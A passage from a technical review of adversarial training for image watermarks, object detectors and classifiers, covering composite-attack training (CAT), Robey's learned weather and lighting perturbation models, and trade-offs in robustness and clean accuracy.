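The gains did not extend to every setting. On a set of videos unlike the training videos, CAT lowered VideoSeal 1.0's capacity on pairs of edits from 104.3 to 99.1, because losses on easier pairs outweighed gains on the hardest. Satheesh and colleagues also tested watermarks that image generators add as they create an image. After geometric edits such as rotation and cropping, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 38% with random training to 52% with CAT on one generator, and from 25% to 35% on another. With an extra layer that realigns shifted images, CAT was far ahead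 of random training on the second generator (72% against 38%) but slightly behind on the first (71% against 74%).

CAT's library contains only conventional edits, but an attacker may also use others. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark with 34 attacks, found that re-creating the image with a generative model damaged watermarks most. Satheesh and colleagues list longer chains and higher-level changes to an image's content as gaps in their study.

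### Learned models of light and weather

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) trains a network G(x, δ) to make changes such as turning a sunny street into a snowy one, because no simple formula can do this. Here x is the image and δ controls, for instance, how much snow appears. The classifier then trains on the usual min-max problem, except that the attacker searches over the allowed values of δ and the classifier sees G(x, δ) instead of x + δ. The idea dates from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), before GAT.

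G learns from two collections of images, such as traffic signs in sun and in snow, which need not show the same signs. Robey mainly uses MUNIT, an image-translation method that separates an image's content from its style. To combine two changes, he feeds the output of a brightness model into a contrast model:

G_contrast(G_brightness(x, δ), δ).

He trains the two models separately, so a developer doesn't need photographs that show both changes at once. The order is fixed. Read literally, the formula uses the same δ twice, so an attacker, unlike in CAA, couldn't choose the two settings independently.

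A learned model can cover changes that CAA's formulas cannot, but its limits are harder to interpret. An interval of 10 degrees means the same thing for every image, while the effect of a given δ depends on what the network has learned. The method also assumes that G never changes the correct label. Chaining adds another risk, because the contrast model receives artificially brightened images that may differ from its training images.

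### Where the parallel with classifiers holds

Training on a single type can make detectors more vulnerable to other attacks. Noise training lowered the detector FCOS's score against AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0. Noise training also made classifiers more vulnerable to mixtures of semantic changes. Noise was still the more useful single type on Faster R-CNN, where it improved all three scores and training on patches alone improved almost nothing. Laidlaw and Feizi found a similar pattern when they compared training on noise, colour changes and warping.

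Hard training examples can also make training fail for classifiers, detectors and watermarks. CAT rewards its attacker for varying its choices. Without that reward, PixelSeal trained on chains read 50.3% of bits correctly, which is no better than guessing. Replacing the attacker with a simpler trial-and-error rule gave a capacity of 75.9 bits on chains, well below the 98.8 from random edits with no attacker. Larger patches caused similar problems for detectors, as composite-only training did for classifiers. Li, Zhu and colleagues start from a network that already withstands noise, as GAT does.

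The effect on unaltered inputs varies more. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean photographs of people from 96.2 to 95.4 and raised it on the rendered scenes from 86.4 to 92.5. Finding people in these images is fairly easy, and there is no published clean score across all 80 categories the detector learned.

CAT improved watermark reading even on unedited images, raising PixelSeal's bit accuracy from 91.8% to 98.6%. The watermark became slightly more intrusive, with a mean squared pixel error about 14% higher, although the image's LPIPS distance from the original did not change. CAT's error also fell faster during training, so part of the improvement may be because the randomly trained system had not finished learning.

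Watermarks also have an advantage over classifiers, because the embedder can learn to hide the bits where edits do little damage, whereas a classifier cannot change where a photograph carries the information it needs. But this advantage has limits. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) reports that training the extractor against adversarial attacks lowers clean accuracy, and that training on ordinary edits, adversarial noise and regeneration together limits robustness. Its method, AdvMark, first counters adversarial noise, mainly by adjusting the embedder, and then optimises the watermarked image itself against ordinary edits and regeneration.
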